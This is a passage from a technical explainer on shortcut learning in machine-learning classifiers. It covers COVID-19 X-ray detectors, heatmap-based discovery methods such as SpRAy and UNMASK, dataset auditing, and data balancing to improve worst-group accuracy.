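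To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small markers that show left and right between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The marker from the COVID-19 image raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 in the other image from about one in a million to about 50%. The opposite swap lowered the estimate for the COVID-19 image only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so the network's answer did not change, although the underlying score moved considerably. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times in each image, and almost none had as large an effect. Swaps on a random sample of other X-rays confirmed that the markers mattered across the dataset.

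The markers were only one of several clues. The networks also responded to the position of the shoulders. When DeGrave and colleagues cropped the edges off the images and retrained the networks, performance at the new hospitals did not improve. DeGrave suggests that the networks switched to other clues. The thesis also describes a test by other researchers in which COVID-19 detectors still did well when given only the borders of X-rays, where no lung disease is visible.

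The scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may still overstate how well the networks detect COVID-19. In both datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and the same network design could identify a patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.95 or more, even on X-rays from the other dataset. A network could therefore gain accuracy at the new hospitals by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing on external data isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. They showed that information about sex was available and useful, but not how much the networks relied on it.

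Ben Ahmed and colleagues found an even larger drop after cropping their images to the lungs. They trained a network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using German X-rays of COVID-19 and NIH X-rays of other pneumonia. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from these sources and 0.38 on images from others. An AUC well below 0.5 suggests the network had learned a feature that went with the opposite label at the new sources. When both classes came from Valencia, the AUC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones.

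### Other reasons for a drop

A model can do worse on new data without using any shortcut. The new patients may be harder to diagnose, the images may be of lower quality, or doctors may have applied the label differently. For example, a network that uses only signs of disease in the lungs might detect 90% of severe cases but 50% of mild ones. It would then detect 82% of all cases at a hospital where 20% are mild, but only 66% at one where 60% are mild, entirely because the mix of patients differs.

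Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten kinds of COVID-19 detector on 20,515 X-rays from hospitals across the United Kingdom. The detectors performed about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on X-rays from a hospital in Granada. They also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases. In the Granada data, 176 of the 426 patients with COVID-19 had mild signs or no visible signs, so differences in severity could explain part of the drop. The Spanish images had also been cropped beforehand and came from one type of scanner, and either of these could have contributed.

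DeGrave and colleagues tested some of these explanations. Most of their COVID-19 images taken from published papers probably showed clear signs of disease, whereas the Valencian images were labelled using laboratory tests, so the positive ones included patients whose lungs might look normal. They therefore counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop in performance remained. Using simpler networks did not remove it either.

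A further experiment by DeGrave is stronger evidence because it kept the external test the same and changed only the training data. The new training set also came from Valencia, but its X-rays with and without COVID-19 were from the same hospitals and period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Valencian set, yet the AUC on the external X-rays rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The difficulty of the external test can't explain that improvement. The new network also did about as well on external X-rays as on held-out ones, which suggests that the earlier scores above 0.99 had greatly overstated how well the networks could diagnose COVID-19.

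A drop in performance on new data is a reason to investigate. Comparing patients with equally severe disease can rule out differences in severity as the explanation, and a paired test can show whether a particular feature contributes. Finding that a feature has an effect doesn't show that it caused the whole drop.

### How many exceptions a test needs

Accuracy by group is often based on very few examples. A test set of 1,000 with 5% exceptions contains only 50 of them. If a model gets 80% of these right, the usual 95% margin of error is

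1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

The true accuracy on the exceptions could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. The margin for each minority group of 25 is about 16 percentage points. The overall accuracy of 95% has a margin of only 1.4 points, so a developer can measure the average precisely and still know little about the exceptions. Reducing the margin for the exceptions to 3 points would take about 680 of them, which means a test set of more than 13,000 examples if the developer collects them at random.

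Reporting only the worst group's accuracy biases the result downward. If the true accuracy is 80% in both minority groups, chance will usually make one measured score lower than the other, and the lower one will average about 75%. Choosing the best of many models by their worst-group accuracy biases the winner's score upward, because the winner was probably lucky on a few examples.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to diagnose skin conditions, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. One of the darker skin types had only 109 test images, so chance could easily explain the variation there. Chance was a less likely explanation in another group, which had 798 images, but the researchers had compared several groups and treated the result as exploratory.

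Wrong labels distort the measurement further by making ordinary pictures look like exceptions. At the 2.8% error rate of three independent votes, the 1,000 test pictures would contain about 27 false exceptions and 49 correctly labelled real ones. A model that recognises every bird would appear to be right on only 49 of these 76 exceptions, or about 65%.

### Models that answer questions about images

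Worst-group accuracy is hard to apply to large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, because their training collections are too large for anyone to annotate for every possible shared feature. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from a model's mistakes instead. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and collected the 11,225 it got wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a shared feature might have caused, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. In a typical case, a model shown someone holding an umbrella in sunshine might answer that it is raining.

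SpuriVerse is a benchmark of 124 questions and their generated images, selected from 194 candidate questions. For each candidate, ten images were generated with the suspected feature and ten without it. A question was kept if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

With only ten images of each kind, some questions could pass this check by chance. If a model had a 50% chance of being right on every image, with or without the feature, it would show a difference of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would do so about 35% of the time. Since 64% of the questions passed, chance can't explain most of them, but some of the 124 features may have little real effect.

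The best of the 15 models Yang and colleagues tested scored 37.9% on the original 124 questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64.0% and 85.5%. The below-chance scores suggest that something in the images leads the models to a particular wrong answer.

However, the comparison exaggerates the problem. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the original questions, but the benchmark consists of questions it had already got wrong. Other models tend to make similar mistakes, so these questions were probably harder for them than average, whatever the cause. On the generated images with the misleading feature, scores were mostly higher, ranging from 23.4% to 51.5%.

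The models were able to answer some of the questions they got wrong. In a separate run, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when the prompt warned it about misleading features and told it to describe them before answering. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell slightly, from 80.5% to 78.6%. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

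## Finding a feature nobody has noticed

Most of the tests described so far require researchers to already suspect a particular feature, and a drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't identify the feature responsible. Researchers have therefore developed ways to find candidate features by examining a model's individual decisions, its errors, its internal activity or the dataset itself.

### Heatmaps

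A heatmap colours each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's answer. For the two-weight model the contributions are easy to find, because the score is a sum. After 50 training steps the weights are 2.0 and 2.4, so a majority example labelled +1 gets the score

2.0 × 0.3 + 2.4 × 1 = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0

The shared feature contributes 80% of the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation extends this idea to neural networks. It works backwards from the output score one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. When it reaches the input, every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the score.

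Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used this method to compare two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a pretrained neural network they had fine-tuned. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image. Both scored well on the test images. For horses, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this watermark, and nobody had noticed that it was typical of horses.

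Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the watermark greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answers, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the watermark made almost no difference to the neural network's answers. Both classifiers had learned from the same photographs, so the watermark made this shortcut possible but didn't guarantee that a classifier would learn it.

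### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Studying thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues built a program called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. It computes a heatmap for every image in a category, links each heatmap to the ones most like it, and calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix of these links. If the heatmaps fall into four separate groups, for example, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. A person then looks at some images from each group and works out what the classifier is responding to.

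SpRAy sorted the older classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups. One group contained heatmaps centred on a horse and rider, and another contained heatmaps centred on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two both reflected the watermark, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy split this single shortcut into two groups because it compares positions in the image without identifying what is there.

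SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that had not relied on the watermark. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heatmaps centred on it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this.

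Sorting works best for a feature that stays in one place. A feature such as contrast affects the whole picture, so a heatmap has no particular region to highlight.

### The wolf and the husky

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether explanations help people recognise a bad classifier. They deliberately trained one on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever the background was snowy or light.

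The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations, which showed only the patches that mattered most to each answer. The researchers found these patches by hiding random parts of a picture and recording how the answer changed.

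| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is visible and easy to name, and the ten pictures included one error of each kind that pointed to it. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation.

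### When people don't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested harder cases. They added artificial features to training images and made sure that the resulting models relied on them. They then assessed three kinds of explanation for a user who did not know what the feature was:

- Feature attribution, which includes heatmaps, scores the parts of the input.
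- Concept activation measures how strongly a concept that a person has chosen, such as "stripes", affects the model's answer.
- Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

All three methods were ineffective when the user did not already know about the feature, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes indicated that models depended on an artificial feature when they did not.

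These results are consistent with the wolf experiment, because the students were looking at something they could recognise. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown features. The aeroplane padding case suggests one way to reconcile the two views. The heatmaps contained the evidence, but people looking at them one at a time missed it, while a program that compared all of them found it.

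### Grouping a model's errors

Another approach is to examine which of the model's answers are wrong, rather than the reasons for them. In the running example, a model that uses only the background misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds over water. Someone who saw these errors sorted into those two groups would probably notice the backgrounds.

Domino, a method from 2022, automates the sorting. It represents each picture as a list of numbers from a model trained on both images and text, so that similar pictures have similar lists. It then looks for clusters of pictures on which the classifier does badly. The same model can also turn phrases into lists of numbers, so Domino can describe a cluster by finding the phrases with the closest lists, such as "a bird in a forest".

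Such a description identifies what the misclassified pictures have in common, which may not be what misled the classifier. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that a group of errors could result from one shortcut, several shortcuts, or a lack of evidence for the right answer. Birds in forests, for example, may just be harder to see. Error grouping also requires labelled exceptions. If every waterbird in the test set is on water, a model that uses only the background makes no errors to group.

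### Switching off internal features

A network's internal activity can also reveal what it has learned, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It takes the activity *a* of one layer, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and rewrites it as a much longer list *h* in which nearly every entry is zero:

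h = max(0, W a + b)

a′ = V h + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖a − a′‖² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + …)

The first term keeps the reconstruction a′ close to the original activity, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of *h* then tends to respond to something more specific, such as water or feathers. To find out what an entry stands for, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate it most. The researcher can then set the entry to zero and run the rest of the network to see whether the network's answer depended on it.

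Marks, Rager and colleagues used this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A person then inspected the internal features that most affected the classifier's answers and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. In a small language model, this raised accuracy on balanced data from about 62% to 88%. The method worked without any exceptions in the training data because the person could judge that gender was irrelevant to the task. However, gender is easy to recognise, and the researchers had created the pattern themselves. An autoencoder also reconstructs a layer's activity imperfectly, so it can miss a feature.

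Achara and colleagues instead use heatmaps to decide which internal activity to suppress. They compare the tested model's heatmaps with those of two other models. One was trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as the background, and the other was trained on the original task using data in which that attribute is balanced. A region counts as evidence of a shortcut if the tested model's heatmap matches the attribute model's there in a way that the balanced model's heatmap doesn't explain. Suppressing activity in these regions while amplifying it in regions relevant to the task generally reduced performance differences between groups. The method can show where a shortcut operates and in which pictures, but somebody has to suspect the attribute first.

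### UNMASK

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to suggest shared features in text that a classifier might be using. Their program then tests whether the classifier uses them and helps to correct the classifier. They applied the program to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that they had fine-tuned on MultiNLI's sentence pairs.

**Proposing rules.** They gave GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs without labels, 40 at a time, and asked for up to five superficial patterns from each batch. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One rule returns true if the second sentence contains a word from a list that includes "never", "no" and "not". This produced 625 candidates. After a second language model checked the code and the program removed near-duplicates, 172 were left.

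**Testing for an association.** The program tested each rule against each label on 70% of the pairs, then retested the successful combinations on the remaining 1,500. The counts below are for the negation rule on those 1,500 pairs, and were calculated from the percentages and odds ratio in the paper.

| | Contradiction | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the second sentence | 158 | 139 | 297 |
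| No negation | 342 | 861 | 1,203 |
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

If negation had nothing to do with the label, about a third of the 297 pairs with negation, or 99, would be contradictions. The odds ratio measures how far the table departs from this:

(158 × 861) / (342 × 139) ≈ 2.86

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a departure this large arises by chance. It treats the totals as fixed and imagines drawing 297 of the 1,500 pairs at random. The probability of drawing exactly k contradictions is

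C(500, k) × C(1000, 297 − k) / C(1500, 297)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. Adding up the probabilities for k = 158 and above gives a result far below one in a billion.

Most rules are less clear-cut. Testing 172 rules against three labels takes 516 tests, and about 26 of them would give a probability below 5% even if none of the rules were related to the labels. The program therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the 516 probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no greater than k/516 × 0.05. It accepts that result and all those before it, which keeps the expected share of chance findings among the accepted results to about 5%.

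The program also discarded rules with an odds ratio below 1.5. It did the same with rules that were true for more than 90% of the examples with a label, because such rules might be part of the label's definition. In the running example, 95% of the waterbirds are on water, so this second filter would discard the feature that the developer needs to find. The program then grouped the remaining rules that tended to be true for the same pairs and kept the ten that scored best.

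To test whether a classifier uses a rule, Ravuru and Srivastava first looked at exceptions to the rule, such as pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. A rule passed if the classifier gave these exceptions the label the rule predicts more often than it gave that label to pairs without the pattern. All ten rules passed for both classifiers.

GPT-4o then edited sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. Applying the rule to each edited pair verified that the pattern was gone, and another language model worked out the edited pair's label without seeing the original. A rule counted as confirmed if the edits lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

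BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six, and the results were the same in three training runs. The table shows five of the rules.

| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | both |
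| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | neither |

The rule in the last row has the highest odds ratio but was not confirmed. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong pattern in the data. That is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it. BERT's probability changed about as much as it did for negation, and the test had only 27 edited pairs. By their own calculation, the test would detect an effect of the size they measured only about a third of the time.

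The edits are also imperfect. In one published example, a sentence about temples in Nepal is edited to replace "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The program counts the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't on the rule's list, but a classifier could easily treat it as a negation. The measured effect may therefore understate how much BERT relies on negation. A human reviewer checked 100 edits and found that 94 had kept the right label.

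Film reviews served as a control. On each of two datasets, the program found ten words or phrases strongly associated with positive or negative reviews, such as "superb" and "terrible". Thirteen of these 20 rules occurred often enough to test, and BERT's answers didn't depend on any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to recognise. But the edits had to preserve that opinion, so other words still expressed it. BERT may still have used the original words when they were present, even though it didn't need them.

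The confirmed rules can help correct the classifier because they sort the training examples into groups without any human group labels. When the rules were used to reduce the weight of examples that the shared features make easy, BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test built to break the word-overlap pattern, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell by at most slightly more than one point. But the corrected BERT still got only 19% and 35% right on two of the three kinds of misleading pair in HANS.

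On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT had 59.0% accuracy on the worst group after ordinary training. Retraining only its last layer on groups built from the rules raised this to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that an earlier study reported with human group labels. One complete search on MultiNLI, including the edits, cost less than $10 in language model fees.

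These gains show that the rules are useful, but not that the program can find something new. Researchers had described the effects of word overlap and negation in these datasets years earlier, and GPT-4o may well have been trained on text about them. A person also still has to review the results, because the editing test can show that a classifier uses a feature but not whether it should. In CivilComments, one of the ten "spurious" features was the use of derogatory words such as "idiot", which is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. Removing such words had the largest effect on both classifiers.

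### Captions and search results

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that rank images by how well they match a text. These rankings often have no right answer to compare against, and so no errors to group. The program has a model caption every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. The program then compares how common each object or description is among the top-ranked images with how common it is in the whole collection.

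When Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces for "person" with a model called AIMv2, captions mentioning an Asian woman were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top results than overall, and smiling was 12.3 points more common. When they repeated the search on another collection of faces, 14 of the 15 associations that could be compared across several models went in the same direction, so most of them probably come from the models rather than from one set of photographs.

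The captions may be biased too. Suppose that the captioner mentions a smile for 60% of smiling people and 10% of others, and that 50% of the people in the top results are smiling, compared with 30% overall. The captions then mention smiles in

- top results: 0.10 + (0.60 − 0.10) × 0.50 = 35%
- all images: 0.10 + (0.60 − 0.10) × 0.30 = 25%

The measured difference is 10 points instead of the true 20, but it has the right sign. Parent and colleagues prove that the sign is always right on average if the captioner mentions a feature more often when it is present than when it is absent.

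However, their proof also assumes that the captioner is equally accurate on the top results and on the rest. If the top results were clearer photographs, the captioner might mention 80% of the smiles there. Even if 30% of the images in both sets showed smiles, the captions would then mention smiles in 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 31% of the top results and 25% of all images. The captioner's uneven accuracy alone would cause this six-point difference, which exceeds the five-point threshold that the program normally uses for reporting an association.

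The program also only counts and doesn't edit images to see whether the ranking changes. For example, a smile may be more common in the top results because smiling people tend to face the camera.

### Background sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) combined heatmaps with captions in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained classifiers to recognise one of five sounds. Every training clip of that sound also contained a certain background sound, such as applause with laughter, and no other clips contained that background, so it matched the label in every training example.

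To explain a classifier's answer, Bolaños and colleagues silenced or masked short segments of a clip, measured the effect on the classifier, and kept only the most important tenth of the recording. Six audio-language models then described what remained. For each model, a language model summarised the descriptions of 30 clips as a list of five concepts, and the researchers kept the concepts that appeared in at least three of the six lists.

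The scores below average the share of target clips and the share of other clips that each classifier got right.

| Target and background | Score with background | Score without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
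| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | none |

Four of the classifiers did significantly worse without the background sound, which shows that they had learned a shortcut. The method described three of these shortcuts clearly, but its description of the fourth, "continuous sound", was so vague that a reader would have to listen to the clips to discover that it was wind. The dog classifier had not learned to rely on the clock, and the method correctly left clocks out, although this is only one control.

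The concepts also included mistakes. The audio-language models described some applause as an explosion and a small dog's cries as sneezing. A developer who didn't know the answers in advance would have to check these suggestions along with the real ones.

### Auditing a dataset before training

A developer can also look for suspicious features before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University built with the US Food and Drug Administration. The tool gives two scores to every attribute recorded with the data, such as a patient's age or the year of an image.

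An attribute's utility is how much information it gives about the label, measured as H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the running example, where the two labels are equally common and the background matches the label in 95% of cases, the utility is 1 − 0.286 ≈ 0.71 bits. The tool also adjusts this score for chance agreement. Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image or text. An attribute is risky only if both scores are high, because a model can't use an attribute it can't detect.

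Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 pictures of skin lesions labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size rank highest, probably because they indicate the camera or clinic. The network could predict the original size even after the researchers had resized all the pictures to the same dimensions. A utility of 0.05 is fairly low. When two labels are equally common, a feature that matches the label about 63% of the time has this utility.

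Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible harm by adding an obvious artificial marker with about the same utility and reversing its relation to the label in the test data. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and their relation to the label seldom reverses completely.

G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a dataset that combines pictures from a cancer clinic, which often include a ruler for measuring tumours, with pictures from a general skin clinic. A model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. If the records name the clinic, the tool might flag the clinic, and someone could then look for differences between the two sets of pictures. If they don't, the tool has no recorded attribute that could point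 to the ruler. An expert must also decide whether a flagged attribute is a flaw, because some attributes, such as a patient's age, are real risk factors for skin cancer.

Requiring several detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, includes 12 detection methods, which its developers tested on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut when there was none, but seven or more never agreed on a false shortcut. But only five detected a weak shortcut, so a developer who required seven to agree would have missed it.

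### What stays hidden

Some features are hard to put into words. UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, which excludes most differences in topic or style. SPELUNKA depends on captions, which rarely mention contrast or compression. With heatmaps and sparse autoencoders, nobody has to name the feature in advance, but a person still has to recognise what they show, which is difficult for a feature such as the sharpness of an X-ray.

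No method that compares frequencies can detect a feature that is present in every example, whatever the label. If all 1,000 bird pictures were taken in summer, a table like the one for negation would have an empty row for winter, and its odds ratio would be undefined. The model might still fail on birds in snow, because it was never trained on one. Someone would find the problem only by thinking of the season or by using data from another one.

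Language models that propose patterns also miss some. On CivilComments, GPT-4o's rules covered six of the eight kinds of identity that human annotators had marked, including religion, race and sexual orientation, but missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava could identify this gap only because the annotations existed. Running several language models, as Bolaños and colleagues did, helps when the models miss different patterns, but all six of their models processed the same clips, and too few agreed on "wind".

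## Reducing the reliance by changing the data

A developer who has found a shared feature can change the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label but the core feature still does. In the running example, the background matches the label in 950 of 1,000 bird pictures. If it matched in only half of them, a model could no longer lower its average loss by using the background alone.

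### Three ways to balance 1,000 examples

The developer can collect 900 more exceptions, discard 900 of the pictures that follow the pattern, or keep the data as they are and count each of the 50 exceptions 19 times in the average loss. In the two-weight model, all three have the same effect. The majority and the exceptions now each make up half of the loss, so the gradients become

- core: 0.3 × (0.5 × p_majority + 0.5 × p_exceptions)
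- shared: 0.5 × p_majority − 0.5 × p_exceptions

Both values of p start at 0.5, so the shared gradient is zero, while the core gradient is still 0.15. As long as the shared weight is zero, both kinds of example have the same margin, and the shared gradient stays at zero. The model therefore learns only the core feature.

The three methods differ in how precisely the data determine an average in which both halves count equally. If individual examples are equally variable, the variance of this average is proportional to

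¼ × (1/majority examples + 1/exceptions)

The inverse of this number is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision.

| Method | Majority | Exceptions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 900 exceptions | 950 | 950 | 1,900 |
| Count exceptions 19 times | 950 | 50 | 190 |
| Discard 900 examples | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Collecting more exceptions is by far the best method, but it requires labelling about 18,000 new pictures if they are chosen at random. Discarding majority pictures loses less than it seems to, because with only 50 exceptions the effective size cannot exceed 200, however many majority pictures there are. But a neural network might have learned something useful from the discarded pictures, such as what feathers look like.

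### Why extra weight can stop working

A model that can memorise examples may undo the effect of the extra weight. Suppose again that every picture has a private feature of size r. Because each exception counts 19 times, the model memorises it 19 times as fast as a majority picture. Then p_exceptions falls below p_majority, the shared gradient becomes positive, and the shared weight starts to grow.

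If training continues indefinitely without a penalty on large weights, putting extra weight on the exceptions makes no difference. The model ends up with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, and this condition is the same however often an example counts. With r = 5, the model still gets new exceptions wrong. Discarding examples changes which ones have to meet the condition. With 50 of each kind, any weight on the shared feature helps as many examples as it hurts, so the smallest solution gives that feature no weight, and the model gets new exceptions right.

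*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the data by discarding examples can improve worst-group accuracy for classifiers that maximise the smallest margin. The proof applies to data with heavy tails, in which extreme examples are fairly common. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) explains that the tails of the small groups matter for these classifiers. A large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these can push the boundary into the small group's region.

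### Balancing compared with special training methods

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared balancing the data with two special training methods. Group DRO keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. Just Train Twice trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first model got wrong many times over. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

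| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Balance groups by weighted sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Balance groups by discarding | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The last three methods need group labels for the training data. They performed about equally well except on MultiNLI, where Group DRO was clearly better. Only about 7% of the MultiNLI pairs contain one of the negation words that define the groups, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Making the six groups equal in size also discards 96% of the data. Yet discarding data worked well on Waterbirds, where it kept only 224 of 4,795 pictures. The network was already pretrained, so it may not have needed many more.

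Discarding was also about seven times faster than Group DRO and depended less on precautions against memorising. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models trained with neither early stopping nor a strong penalty on large weights, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for weighted sampling and 1.5 for discarding. Early stopping makes the two methods more alike because weighted sampling then also leaves out many majority examples. If a developer stops after drawing 1,000 examples from the running data, half from the exceptions, the model sees each exception about ten times but only about 389 different pictures from the majority's 950.

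Ordinary training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, compared with 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues'. Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, ordinary training lost 15.6 points across the four datasets and discarding examples lost 10.4. Group labels for a validation set can therefore matter more than group labels for the training data.

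Balancing only the ordinary labels requires no group labels, but it is less reliable. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that giving extra weight to the rarer label could lose its benefit in long training runs, probably because the models memorised the few exceptions with that label. Discarding examples of the more common label hurt performance on Waterbirds. It left less than a third of the landbirds and also reduced the 184 landbirds over water, which are the exceptions a model needs to see. A mixture of the two methods, which discards some examples and samples the rest unevenly, did better than either on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

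Balance also explains part of the success of more elaborate methods. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining just a network's last layer on held-out data clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

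### When balancing fails

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) tested balancing on pictures of handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was small or large, and the shared feature was a strip of red or blue noise at the top. Balancing the colours raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%.

They then changed the pictures so that the noise was one colour if the digit was large or a second, hidden attribute was present, and the other colour if neither was true. Even if all four combinations of label and attribute are equally common, the other colour occurs only with small digits. The colour therefore still helped predict the label after the attribute was balanced, and worst-group accuracy was 0%. A developer has to balance the features in the model's input, which may differ from the attribute in the records.

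### Designing the collection

Good collection design prevents links between features and labels from arising, and can do so even for features nobody has noticed. Suppose a clinic has two scanners and wants to scan 20 ill and 20 healthy people. It can pair each ill person with a healthy one, scan both on the same device on the same day, and toss a coin to decide who goes first. Neither the device nor the day can then predict the label, and a sensor that fails halfway through the project will affect as many scans of healthy people as of ill people. Assigning people to devices one by one at random is less reliable in a group this small.

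Similarly, photographing one of Dietterich's insects from each class per session, in random order, would have spread the bubbles over all 54 classes.

Collecting data from several sites makes it more varied, but every site has to supply all the labels in similar proportions. Otherwise a network can use the site to predict the label, as with Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector. Balanced sources can matter more than the number of images, as in DeGrave's COVID-19 experiment with matched hospitals and periods.

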